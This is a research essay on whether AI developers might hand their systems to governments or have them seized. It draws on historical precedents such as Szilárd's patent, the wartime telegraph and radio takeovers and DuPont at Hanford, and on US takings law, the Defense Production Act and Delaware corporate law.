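The physicist Leó Szilárd owned a patent on the idea behind nuclear weapons. In London in 1933, he realised that some element might release two neutrons, the uncharged particles in an atom's nucleus, each time it absorbed one. Each generation of neutrons would then be larger than the last, and the chain reaction would release enormous energy. He applied for patents in 1934 and described how a large enough mass of such a material could explode.

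Szilárd did not want Germany to read his patent. Under British law a patent could stay secret only if its owner assigned it to the government, so he offered it to the armed services. The War Office saw no reason for secrecy, but the Admiralty, which ran the navy, accepted the patent in 1936. Szilárd asked for no payment. The patent stayed secret until 1949.

This case comes closest to a true precedent. A private owner gave a public body rights to a potentially devastating technology for free, though he could have kept them. He is also the only owner among these cases who acted because he feared what the technology could do, which is the motive some AI developers profess.

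However, Szilárd had only an idea, not a working system, because nobody yet knew of an element that would sustain the reaction. In December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that he no longer saw a need to keep the patent. Within weeks he learned that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom, and he cabled to withdraw his letter.

The Admiralty gained legal rights and a secret document, but little control over nuclear energy. Once the news about uranium was out, other physicists could work out the chain reaction for themselves, and a French team led by Frédéric Joliot took out patents. If an AI developer surrendered its system when rivals were only months behind, public authorities would likewise gain little control over the technology.

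Szilárd also gave up little by giving the patent away. He had no investors, staff or customers, and the patent earned nothing. During the war, when his nuclear inventions had become valuable, he bargained with the US Army over payment for them.

### Payment for slow neutrons

Enrico Fermi and his colleagues held a patent on a process for slowing neutrons. In Rome in October 1934, Fermi placed a block of paraffin wax between a neutron source and various target materials, and the targets became far more radioactive than they had without the wax. Hydrogen in the wax had slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to react with the nuclei they met. Nuclear reactors, including those that made plutonium for bombs, came to depend on this process.

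*For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti, 2006) traces the long dispute that followed. The US government used the process during the war and promised compensation, but did not pay it. A 1946 law created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that could buy atomic patents. Its managers used the same law to argue that they owed the inventors nothing. The anti-communist campaign of the time further weakened the inventors' position, and one of them, Bruno Pontecorvo, had moved to the Soviet Union in 1950. In 1953 the commission paid $300,000, far less than the two sides had first agreed.

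Of all these technologies, slow neutrons are the most clearly dangerous. But the inventors did not hand over control in the settlement, because the government already controlled the reactors. Their patent gave them a claim to money but no practical way to stop the government from using their process. They were also only partly private developers, since they had done the work at a state university.

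The settlement shows that an owner's bargaining position weakens once the state has what it needs. The British telegraph companies agreed on a formula for the price while they still ran the network, and most received far more than their capital. Fermi's group bargained after the government had built an industry on their process, then waited years and accepted a reduced sum. An AI developer's lawyers could cite both cases as reasons to settle the price before handing anything over.

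### Inventions released to everyone

People often cite several other inventions as gifts to the public, but most of the owners gave up only the right to stop others from using their inventions.

Louis Daguerre, who developed the first practical form of photography, tried to sell it by public subscription in 1838, but too few people subscribed. In August 1839 the French state bought the process from him and from Isidore Niépce, the son of his late partner. Daguerre received a pension of 6,000 francs a year and Niépce one of 4,000. The physicist and politician François Arago then announced the method in public, and France let anyone use it except in England, where Daguerre's agent had applied for a patent a few days earlier.

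Daguerre and Morse both offered their inventions to the state when private money was hard to find. The French government bought Daguerre's photographic process to publish it, and so gave up control of it at once.

Frederick Banting, Charles Best and James Collip sold their patent rights to insulin to the University of Toronto for one dollar each, to prevent anyone from monopolising the drug. The university licensed manufacturers and set standards for the strength and purity of what they sold, which gave it real power over production. But the university was publicly funded rather than a government agency, and insulin was not a threat to national security.

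Jonas Salk's polio vaccine is a weaker case because he may have had no legal monopoly to give up. When a television interviewer asked in 1955 who owned the patent, Salk answered that the people did, and asked whether one could patent the sun. A charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, had paid for much of the work with donations from the public. Its lawyers had already looked into a patent and concluded that the vaccine probably did not qualify.

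Volvo is the only company here that gave up a technology without payment. Its engineer Nils Bohlin designed the modern three-point seat belt, which Volvo introduced in 1959, and the company let other carmakers use the patented design for free. Volvo's decision shows that a company with outside shareholders can make a public-spirited gift. It gave up licence fees and perhaps a selling point, but it still decided what cars to build and kept the profits from selling them. An AI developer that published a safety technique would make a similar sacrifice.

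The World Wide Web is not an example of a private owner giving up a technology, although its release changed the world more than any of these gifts. Tim Berners-Lee invented it at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, and CERN put the basic software in the public domain on 30 April 1993. CERN is an organisation of governments, so the web had no private owner to give it up. The release was also the reverse of a handover to public control, because a public body gave up its rights and private companies were among those who gained.

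### How the cases compare

The table shows whether each case met each of the five tests. "In part" means the case met a test only to some degree, as when the inventors worked at a public university.

| Case | Private builder | Dangerous on a national scale | Real choice | Control changed hands | Public recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morse's telegraph, 1844–45 | Yes | No | Yes | No (offer refused) | Yes |
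| British telegraphs, 1868–70 | Yes | No | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Szilárd's patent, 1936 | Yes | Not yet | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Fermi group's patent, 1953 | In part | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Daguerreotype, 1839 | Yes | No | Yes | No (published) | In part |
| Insulin, 1923 | In part | No | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Polio vaccine, 1955 | Yes | No | In part | No | No |
| Volvo's seat belt, 1959 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
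| World Wide Web, 1993 | No | No | Yes | No | No |

No case passes all five tests, so the historical premise holds in its strict form. Szilárd comes closest, and counting his patent as a handover would double Laplace's estimate of the chance of another. The looser premise that private owners never offer an important technology to the state is false, because Morse and Daguerre both did.

The owners who gave up the most for the least money were individuals with no investors to repay. Szilárd took nothing, and the insulin researchers took a dollar each. In the other cases, outside investors either expected payment or gave up little. Morse's partners would have shared the $100,000, the Electric's investors sold for more than twice the company's capital, and Volvo's shareholders kept the whole car business.

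These cases can't show how often owners give up control, because they are famous for looking like gifts to the public. Most inventors and companies never approached a government, and histories rarely mention that they didn't. The cases are more useful for showing which conditions go with which kind of transfer. A leading AI developer has a working business, outside investors and plenty of private buyers for its shares, so it resembles the Electric far more than Szilárd. If it behaved as the Electric did, it would oppose a purchase, offer to be regulated instead, and sell at a high price once the government had made staying private less attractive.

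## How states have taken control without consent, and whether the US still could

The British government acquired the country's telegraph network by pressuring the owners and then paying them well. The US government has sometimes acted first and bargained later. In the First World War it took over the radio, telegraph and telephone networks. In later decades it kept atomic energy out of private hands, barred inventors from disclosing their work and made AT&T share its patents. The methods it used in each case affect what it could do to an AI developer today.

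### Radio, 1917 to 1920

The Radio Act of 1912 let the president close or take control of any radio station in wartime. Woodrow Wilson used that power on 6 April 1917, the day the United States went to war with Germany. As Janson and Yoo recount in *The Wires Go to War* (2013), the Navy added more than 50 commercial stations to its own network and shut the rest. Amateurs had to lower their antennas and seal their transmitters.

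The Navy also wanted better equipment, but several owners held patents on different parts of the vacuum tube, and each could block the others. Franklin D. Roosevelt, then a senior Navy official, promised to protect manufacturers from any patent claims. When the Supreme Court ruled in 1918 that contractors were still liable, Congress changed the law so that patent owners could sue only the government. A version of that rule still lets the United States use a patented invention without permission, and the owner can only claim payment afterwards.

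Ten days after the war ended, a bill in Congress proposed giving the Navy permanent control of radio. Wilson supported it, but the Navy had alienated the large companies and the amateurs, and it was quarrelling with the Army, the Post Office and the Commerce Department over who should run the system. Congress shelved the bill and barred the Navy from buying any more radio companies.

The Navy still refused to give the industry back to its largest firm, American Marconi, because it believed that British interests controlled the company. It asked General Electric to help create a new company, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). American Marconi transferred all its assets to RCA in exchange for shares, and RCA's charter limited foreigners to 20% of the stock. The government gave up running radio but strongly influenced who owned it. It might accept a similar arrangement with an AI developer,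 particularly if its main worry was foreign influence.

### The telephone and telegraph, 1918 to 1919

Taking over the telephone and telegraph required a new law. Albert Burleson, the Postmaster General, had wanted public ownership for years, and the war gave him new arguments for it. In June 1918 telegraph operators were threatening to strike, and he warned that spies could use the private networks. The president of Western Union, the main telegraph company, told senators that he saw no need for a takeover. The House passed the bill by 222 votes to 4, and President Wilson signed it on 16 July, 19 days after its introduction. Wilson had said he would use the power only if there was a strike, but he used it six days after signing the bill, when there was no strike.

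Little changed inside the companies. The Post Office had nobody who could run a telephone network, so Burleson ordered all employees to carry on with their jobs and report to the same managers. In December he handed operations to a board made up entirely of industry executives. An agency that seized an AI developer would probably depend on existing staff in the same way, and would have legal control well before it could use much of it.

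AT&T did well out of the arrangement. Its president, Theodore Vail, privately felt helpless, but he offered Burleson full cooperation and let him decide how much to pay the company. Their contract kept AT&T's dividend at $8 a share. The government also paid the company's taxes, made a generous allowance for depreciation and covered any losses. Janson and Yoo conclude that the government effectively guaranteed AT&T's earlier rate of return while taking on all the risk.

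This amounted to renting the network. A document in the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library's *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems* valued the physical property of AT&T's Bell System at about $1.2 billion. Its author thought the public's main objection to keeping the system was the cost of buying so much property in wartime, and suggested that the government could continue making annual payments instead. Renting might work even better for taking over an AI developer, because the government would not be paying full price for models that soon become outdated.

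The government lost money and then public support. It raised telephone charges but still owed AT&T $13 million, of which the company forgave $4 million. Courts in ten states blocked some of the increases. In June 1919 the Supreme Court overruled them by eight votes to one, holding that the war power extended even to local telephone rates. By then the companies, the unions and the state regulators wanted the networks returned to private control. The congressman who sponsored the takeover said he owed his constituents an apology if government control meant higher charges.

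The law had limited government control to the duration of the war, and Congress returned the wires on 31 July 1919, a year after the takeover. AT&T emerged stronger because Burleson had encouraged telephone companies to merge, which antitrust officials had discouraged before the war.

### The aircraft patent pool of 1917

The government got what it wanted from aircraft makers without seizing anything. In December 1916 the Wright-Martin company, which had acquired the Wright brothers' patent, wrote to the main American manufacturers. According to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, it asked for 5% of the cost of every aeroplane, with a minimum of $10,000 a year. The Army and Navy expected manufacturers to pass this fee on to them. In February 1917 Congress passed a spending bill that let the military acquire essential aircraft patents "by purchase, condemnation, donation, or otherwise",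 where condemnation means compulsory purchase.

A government advisory committee then proposed a patent pool, in which each manufacturer would let the others use its patents for a fixed fee. Wright-Martin held out for more money. It gave in once Congress had passed the law, according to *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* (Bittlingmayer, 1988), which attributes the modest fees largely to the threat of government action. Members paid $200 for each aeroplane they built, of which $135 went to Wright-Martin and $40 to its rival Curtiss, up to a total of $2 million each. Wright-Martin had previously demanded as much as $1,000 per aeroplane. The government also rewarded both companies with military contracts worth millions of dollars as soon as they agreed.

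Whether Wright-Martin had been holding back the industry is disputed. Oxford University Press' *How the US government invented and exploited the "patent troll" hold-up myth* (2014) argues that officials made up the problem to get patents cheaply. It points out that the pool cut the Wright royalty to about 1%, although Congress considered 5% fair for patents owned by enemy nationals. It also says that patenting declined afterwards and aircraft sales barely grew for a decade, but it offers the link to the pool only as a hypothesis. The end of wartime orders could explain much of that.

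Wright-Martin's investors had paid between $250,000 and $500,000 for the patent, and despite the low royalty, it had earned $2 million under the pool by 1933.

The pool lasted until 1975, when the manufacturers dissolved it to settle an antitrust case. It probably survived so long because the companies ran it themselves and benefited from it. The government got cheap access to the patents but never decided what the companies built for other customers.

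### Atomic energy

The government owned the plutonium plants at Hanford, in Washington State, from the start, so it did not have to seize them. In December 1942 the Army hired the chemical company DuPont to build and run them. Critics had called DuPont a "merchant of death" for its profits in the First World War, and its leaders wanted to avoid the same criticism again. According to Hagley's *DuPont Company Manhattan Project records*, the company accepted a fee of one dollar and agreed to return any profit. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* adds that DuPont insisted on having no patent rights, but asked the government to protect it against losses.

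In early 1943, about 1,500 residents of the Hanford area learned that the government had acquired their land under its war powers, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*.

DuPont's president said the company had no intention of staying in the atomic weapons business. Yet in 1950 it agreed to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb, again for one dollar and with all patents going to the government, as Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported. DuPont is a good precedent for a company that builds a devastating technology without trying to own it. But it had a profitable chemical business to support it and had not invested its shareholders' money in the bomb. Google could perhaps run an AI project on such terms, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business to support them.

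The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned the wartime arrangement into a peacetime monopoly. It gave the Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of every plant that could make it in quantity. It abolished private patents on atomic weapons and made information about them secret from the moment anyone produced it. Congress promised just compensation to private owners, but there were few of them. One was Enrico Fermi's group, which fought for years over its slow-neutron patent. The Act mostly kept companies out of an industry the government had built, which was far easier than removing them from one they had built would have been.

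Congress relaxed the government's nuclear monopoly in 1954 because it wanted companies to build power stations. Companies could then own reactors under licence and patent civilian inventions, and from 1964 they could also own the fuel. The government kept control of weapons. Congress could separate civilian from military uses because a power station and a bomb are different machines, whereas a single AI model can have both everyday and dangerous uses.

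### Secrecy orders and the AT&T decree

The government can also restrict an invention by forbidding its inventor to disclose it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, federal agencies can have the patent office issue an order sealing a patent application, and can renew the order every year. Inventors who break the order can lose their patent rights or go to prison. Some orders date from the early 1940s and probably concern nuclear technology, according to the trade magazine Financial Advisor.

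Inventors under a secrecy order can ask for compensation, but they struggle to prove a loss because there is no market for an invention that nobody can discuss. James Linick, an engineer, sued the Army for $2.5 million and lost when the judge found no evidence that his idea was valuable. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple who had designed a way to confuse heat-seeking missiles, spent five years on their claim before suing in 2014. The government then lifted the order and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that no dispute remained.

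Secrecy orders would give the government little power over AI developers, who can keep their methods secret instead of patenting them. The orders also silence an inventor without putting the invention under public control. But if the government took a model that a company had used only internally, the company could face the same problem of proving a loss, because it would have no sales to show what the model was worth.

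The US government used antitrust law to gain some control over AT&T's inventions in 1956. The Justice Department had accused the company of shutting rivals out of the market for telephone equipment. Under the settlement, AT&T kept its manufacturing arm but had to license all its existing patents to others without royalties, including those unrelated to telephones.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found that the decree increased the number of inventions building on AT&T's patents by 17%, mainly because of young and small companies. In the final version, published in 2020, Watzinger and colleagues compared the patents with closely matched ones from other owners and found that the increase lasted but occurred only outside telecommunications. AT&T still dominated the telephone business, so free patents may not have been enough to let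 competitors in.

A similar decree against an AI developer would spread its technology among rivals without putting it under public control.

### What prompted each measure and how long it lasted

| Measure | What prompted it | What the owners received | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, 1917 | War | Payment for companies the Navy bought; RCA shares for American Marconi | About three years |
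| Telephone and telegraph, 1918 | Threat of a strike, fear of spies | AT&T's usual dividend, with losses covered | One year |
| Aircraft patents, 1917 | Military demand for aeroplanes | Up to $2 million each for the two main owners | Until 1975 |
| Hanford, 1942 | The atomic bomb project | Costs plus one dollar for DuPont | Public from the start |
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Peacetime control of the bomb | Just compensation for the few private owners | Until 1954 for power stations; weapons still public |
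| Secrecy orders, 1951 onwards | Patent applications that worry an agency | Usually nothing | Renewable every year, sometimes for decades |
| AT&T decree, 1956 | Antitrust suit | Nothing for existing patents | The life of the patents |

Government control lasted longest over nuclear weapons, which had never been a private business. The radio and telephone companies had owners who wanted their property back and customers who blamed officials for high prices or poor service. An AI developer has both, so the government would probably come under pressure to return control to the owners once the emergency passed. That would be a serious problem if the danger outlasted the emergency, because a company that got its model back in a year might resume the work that had caused the alarm.

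### The price of a seizure today

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment does not stop the government from seizing an AI developer for public use if it pays just compensation. Porcaro (2026) notes in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the government can take almost any kind of property, including patents, copyrights and shares in a company. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can also count as property under the clause, so it probably covers a developer's unpublished training methods, and perhaps its model weights.

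Courts usually set compensation at market value. They measure the owner's loss, not the government's gain, so a company could not charge more because its model had become vital to national defence. Compensation could still be very large. Anthropic is seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it sells shares to the public, about a fifth of annual federal spending.

The government usually owes nothing if it restricts the use of property without taking it. The Commerce Department's June 2026 export-control directive against Anthropic's two models was such a restriction. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. The government could thus stop a model's release within days without buying anything, but it could not use the directive to run the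 company or direct its research.

### The limit on a president acting alone

In April 1952, during the Korean War, a strike threatened to close most American steel mills. President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take them over. The steel companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president had exceeded his powers. No law authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered granting such a power five years earlier and decided against it.

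Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's wishes. Wilson's takeovers in the First World War were in the strongest position because Congress had authorised each of them by statute. A president who wanted to seize an AI developer would also need a statute.

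The obvious law to consider is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence. It originally also let them requisition property. Truman's lawyers could have tried to use that power in 1952 but considered the procedure too slow. Congress did not renew the power in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending.

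Three parts of the Defense Production Act remain. One lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of others, as the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* explains. Another provides loans, subsidies and purchases to increase production. The third includes powers to collect information from industry. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to make AI developers report their safety tests and large computing clusters.

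None of these powers lets the government take ownership of a company, but the first might achieve something close to it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes how the government would compel a developer to accept contracts for a national project, then use its authority over the distribution of supplies to claim the computing power needed for training. A company outside the project would keep its shareholders but could not train a leading model. The paper acknowledges that experts disagree about whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The developer could argue that the government was recreating the power that Congress let lapse in 1953, which would put the president in Jackson's weakest position.

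The Act is also temporary. Congress extended it from September 2025 to January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and later set most of its powers to expire on 30 September 2026. A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would extend them for five years but set conditions on when a president could put government orders first. In October 2026 the administration was still announcing projects under the Act, including $42 million for a natural gas pipeline to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). If a gas pipeline counts as national defence, an AI system that can break into computer networks surely could too. It is harder to say which actions the Act permits.

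Two older laws come closer to outright seizure. The Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president take possession of a plant if its owner refuses certain orders for military goods. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president take over communications facilities in wartime. Both require the government to compensate the owner. Congress wrote neither law with AI in mind, so a court would have to decide whether a trained model counts as a military good, or a data centre as a communications facility.

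Congress could settle the matter by passing a new law. It needed only 19 days to pass one in 1918, though the country was at war and the president's party controlled both chambers. A recent draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, according to the Cairo Review, which describes this as an early sign of contingency planning.

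The government can also acquire shares by agreement. By November 2026 it held stakes in 40 companies. In *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, Klaassen (2026) says the government took these stakes to gain control, not to rescue companies as in past bailouts.

The United States could therefore still seize an AI developer if Congress agreed. A president acting alone could probably block a model or divert a company's supplies, but would struggle in court to justify taking ownership of the company.

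### Seizing two shares instead of a company

Porcaro asks whether the government could avoid most of the cost of a seizure. He begins with an imaginary company of 100 million shares worth $2 each. If the government seized them all at the market price, it would pay $200 million and control the company. The shareholders might demand more, arguing that buyers usually pay a premium for a whole company. If the president had acted alone, they could also cite *Youngstown*. But if a court found that the government had proper authority, the price would probably be close to $200 million.

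To spend less, a government could seize only 51% of the shares, for $102 million, and then replace the directors and executives. The remaining shareholders might argue that the government had effectively taken their property too. They would have a good case if the government shut the company down, but a weaker one if it ran the business much as before.

This works because every share in the imaginary company carries the same vote and the same claim to profits. Many technology companies separate voting power from the claim to profits. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls 61% of the votes.

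Anthropic plans to go further, with two special shares that carry power but no claim to its profits or assets. One lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust appoint a majority of the board. The other gives a company owned by the founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The government could control Anthropic by seizing both.

| What the government seizes | Approximate cost | Would it control the company? |
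|---|---|---|
| All of the imaginary company | $200 million | Yes |
| 51% of the imaginary company | $102 million | Yes |
| 51% of Anthropic's ordinary shares | $714 billion | No |
| All of Anthropic's ordinary shares | $1.4 trillion | No |
| Anthropic's two special shares | Unknown, but probably far less than $1.4 trillion | Yes |

The rows for ordinary shares follow from the voting rules, under which even someone who owned every ordinary share would have only 49.9% of the general vote and could not appoint most of the board. The structure protects Anthropic from an investor who tries to buy control, but it also concentrates control in two pieces of property that a government could take.

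Porcaro doubts that a court would set the compensation at zero, because control of Anthropic is clearly worth something. Its value is hard to estimate, since the special shares have no market price and pay no dividends. If compensation depends on what the owner loses, the trustees would lose influence but no money, because they have no financial stake. The founders would keep their ordinary shares, although the price might fall.

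Other shareholders could sue over that fall in price, but Porcaro thinks their case might be surprisingly weak. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can already put its public purpose ahead of profit. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic also warns investors that the trust may act against their financial interests. The government could argue that the shareholders knew they would not control the company when they bought their shares, and that they still own those shares.

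Porcaro calls the approach novel and expects that a court might be sceptical. A judge could decide that the government had in effect taken the whole company and should pay for all of it. The low price would also not settle whether the government had the authority to take the shares, because *Youngstown* would apply to two shares as much as to a steel mill. Anthropic could also try to protect itself in advance. Founders' shares in many companies lose their extra votes when someone else acquires them, and a similar rule might leave the government with two worthless shares, though a court might refuse to enforce a rule designed to defeat a lawful seizure.

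Neither share would stop the engineers from leaving, and the government would need them as much as the Post Office needed the telephone staff in 1918.

Porcaro thinks a seizure is unlikely in the near future. He suggests it could follow a war, the discovery that the company was close to an especially dangerous technology, or another dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026. His scenario matters even if it never happens, because the government can more credibly threaten a cheap seizure than one that costs $1.4 trillion.

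### What the threat does to a voluntary handover

The threat of seizure can lead a company to consent. Wright-Martin joined the patent pool after Congress made condemnation possible, and Vail cooperated when he believed that AT&T had no choice. His cooperation helped AT&T keep its dividend and its managers. An AI developer that expected to lose control anyway might reasonably offer it early and ask for good terms.

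The effect of a threat of seizure on the owners' decision depends on how much compensation they expect. Suppose the owners of Porcaro's imaginary company care only about money and see a 30% chance of seizure if they refuse to sell. If they expect compensation of $200 million, the company's full value, the threat has no effect. If they expect only $100 million, refusing to sell is worth 0.7 × $200 million + 0.3 × $100 million, or $170 million, and they should accept any higher offer. If they expect $20 million, refusing is worth only $146 million.

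Paying owners just compensation therefore protects them but also weakens the threat of seizure. The threat would be stronger if the government could carry out the kind of cheap seizure Porcaro describes. Founders who value control for its own sake would feel threatened even if fully compensated, because money would not replace it.

A developer might instead try to move abroad, out of the government's reach. It could copy its model weights to another country in hours, but data centres are much harder to move. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced systems, so few other countries could host a leading developer. Export controls could also make it illegal to transfer the weights. Customers can move more easily, and the Cairo Review warns that each increase in Washington's control over American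 models makes freely available ones, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive.

A company could try to avoid government control through secrecy, which is easier than relocating and more dangerous. The Cairo Review lists developments that could push Washington toward tighter control, up to nationalization. One is a model that crosses a widely recognised threshold of danger, especially if its developer admits that general release would be unsafe. Reporting test results honestly could therefore give the government grounds to seize the company, so it might test less thoroughly, describe the results in milder terms or keep the model for internal use.

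Hiding a dangerous model is also risky for the company, because the list includes a major advance that officials learn about too late. Mills's sources have already described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither company could count on keeping a dangerous one secret for long.

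## What investors and company law allow a board to give away

A chief executive who wanted to hand over a system would need the directors' agreement and might need a shareholder vote. Lenders, suppliers and staff could also make the decision expensive. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs what their directors can do.

### Directors' duties in an ordinary company

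Directors of an ordinary Delaware company, such as Alphabet, must inform themselves before they decide and must put the company's interests ahead of their own. If they do both, courts seldom second-guess their decisions. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calls this "business judgment rule" a bedrock doctrine.

The rule leaves directors a lot of room if they can connect their decision to the shareholders' interests. They could argue that giving up a dangerous system protects the company from lawsuits, or from a seizure on worse terms. The argument that humanity needed the system more than shareholders did would be weaker. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the founders of the classified-advertising site craigslist had adopted a measure against eBay, a minority shareholder, and defended it by saying that they ran the site as a service to its users. Delaware's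 Court of Chancery struck the measure down because directors of a for-profit company cannot openly pursue a policy of not maximising its value for shareholders.

Some transfers are so one-sided that a business reason cannot justify them. Delaware courts call a transaction waste if the company gets so little in return that no businessperson of ordinary, sound judgment would think the exchange adequate. Shareholders rarely win waste claims. In 2006 the state's Supreme Court found no waste in Disney's payment of about $130 million to Michael Ovitz, a president it had dismissed after 14 months. But Disney had promised him the money in a contract, whereas a developer that gave away its main system might get nothing in return. Under long-standing precedent, only a unanimous vote of shareholders can approve waste, so a majority vote would not be enough.

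Delaware law allows companies to donate for the public welfare and to give aid in a war or other national emergency. The courts ask whether the size of the gift is reasonable. In *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* (1969), the Court of Chancery approved a donation of about $528,000 to a charity, using the limit on tax-deductible gifts as a guide. On that basis, a developer could probably donate computing time, or a copy of a model for defending the electricity grid. The precedents offer little guidance on a gift as large as the system on which the whole business depends.

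An ordinary board might have a purely financial reason to get rid of a dangerous system. Suppose a company is worth $852 billion, including $50 billion for an unreleased model that might cause an accident that bankrupts the company. Shareholders are better off without the model if the chance of that accident is above about 6% (50/852). But the directors could avoid the accident more cheaply by deleting the model or locking it away, which would leave them in control. Shareholders also cannot lose more than their shares are worth, even if the accident does far more damage to everyone else, so directors who think only of shareholders will underestimate the danger.

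### When shareholders must vote

Under Section 271 of the Delaware Code, in *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, a company that wants to sell, lease or exchange "all or substantially all" of its assets needs approval from the holders of a majority of its outstanding voting shares, at a meeting called with at least 20 days' notice. A board that discovered a dangerous system might therefore wait three weeks for a vote, and in the meantime would have to tell shareholders what it proposed to hand over.

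Faegre Drinker's *Is a Stockholder Vote Necessary?* (2022), a law firm's guide to the cases, explains how judges decide whether a sale covers "substantially all" of a company's assets. They consider both how much the company is selling and whether the sale changes what the company exists to do, rather than applying a fixed percentage.

| Case | Share of assets sold | Did shareholders have to vote? | Main reason |
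|---|---|---|---|
| *Katz v. Bregman* (1981) | 51% | Yes | The company abandoned its historically profitable line of business |
| *Hollinger* (2004) | 56–57% | No | A profitable newspaper business remained |
| *Thorpe v. Cerbco* (1995) | 68% | Yes | The company sold its main source of profit |
| *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) | 80% | No | The company existed to hold and sell investments |

A board could probably give the government a veto over model releases without a shareholder vote, because no asset would leave the company. Alphabet could perhaps transfer all of Google DeepMind's models without one, since its search and advertising business would remain large and profitable. Anthropic and OpenAI would find it harder to avoid a vote if they gave up more than one model.

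A single unreleased model is a difficult case because giving it up would not reduce the company's current revenue, but the company may need it to build its next products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's stock-market filing as a plan to have AI build better AI, and as a warning that the business will otherwise lose to its rivals. A shareholder could argue that surrendering the model that does this work changes the company's whole purpose.

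Section 271 does not mention gifts, but a court is unlikely to let directors give away assets without a vote when they would need one to sell them. Operational control is also hard to classify. The company might keep legal ownership while officials directed its training runs, and a court would have to decide whether that was a lease.

Financial distress doesn't remove the need for a shareholder vote. The law firm Stradley Ronon describes a case involving the company Stream TV, in which the Delaware Supreme Court refused to recognise an exception for insolvent companies. The court noted that Stream TV's charter also required one class of shareholders to approve any transfer of substantially all its assets or intellectual property. An AI developer's charter could give a group of investors a similar veto.

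The law makes an exception for assets a company has pledged to a lender. The lender can take them after a default without a shareholder vote, or the board can agree to transfer them to settle the debt if they are worth no more than the debt cancelled. A government that had lent heavily against a failing developer's models could obtain them this way.

If a transfer required a shareholder vote, Anthropic's founders could probably approve it without any other shareholder's support, because they control a majority of the general vote.

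### What public benefit status changes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI became one in October 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in each company's charter. Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

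This removes the difficulty the craigslist founders faced, because a board could openly say it was giving up profit to protect the public. The directors satisfy their duties if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This resembles the test for waste, but a court would now consider whether the decision was sensible, and a sensible person might well approve of giving up profit to prevent a catastrophe. Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict also have strong protection from paying damages personally if a court decides they struck the wrong balance. A court could still block the transfer before it happened.

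The same law gives the public no way to demand a handover. Directors owe people outside the company no duty based on its public purpose, so someone a model might harm cannot sue if they neglect that purpose. Only shareholders can sue over the board's failure to balance the three interests, and they will usually complain that it gave too little weight to their money. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that scholars doubt whether such laws can hold directors to a social mission. Some think the status is nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects ordinary directors who consider other people's interests.

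Section 367 limits which shareholders can bring this claim. In a private company, they must together own at least 2% of the shares, which would be worth $17 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. In a listed company, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic (2026) announced that its shares had begun trading on 19 November at an offering price of $83, so about 24,100 shares would be enough at that price. In May, before the listing, shareholders would have needed 2% of the company's $965 billion valuation, or $19.3 billion worth of shares.

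Going public therefore made it thousands of times cheaper to qualify to sue Anthropic's board over a handover. Such a lawsuit is no easier to win, because the directors have the same protection as before, but even a weak one can delay the handover. A shareholder might also avoid the ownership requirement by alleging waste or the lack of a required vote instead.

### Commitments to suppliers and lenders

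Company law would probably let the board of a public benefit corporation make a large sacrifice for safety, though the company would still have to pay its bills. By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion left, according to Mowshowitz. Its November listing raised another $91.6 billion before costs, and seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA, bought another $26 billion of shares. A company with that much unspent cash could in principle stop work and return some of it to investors.

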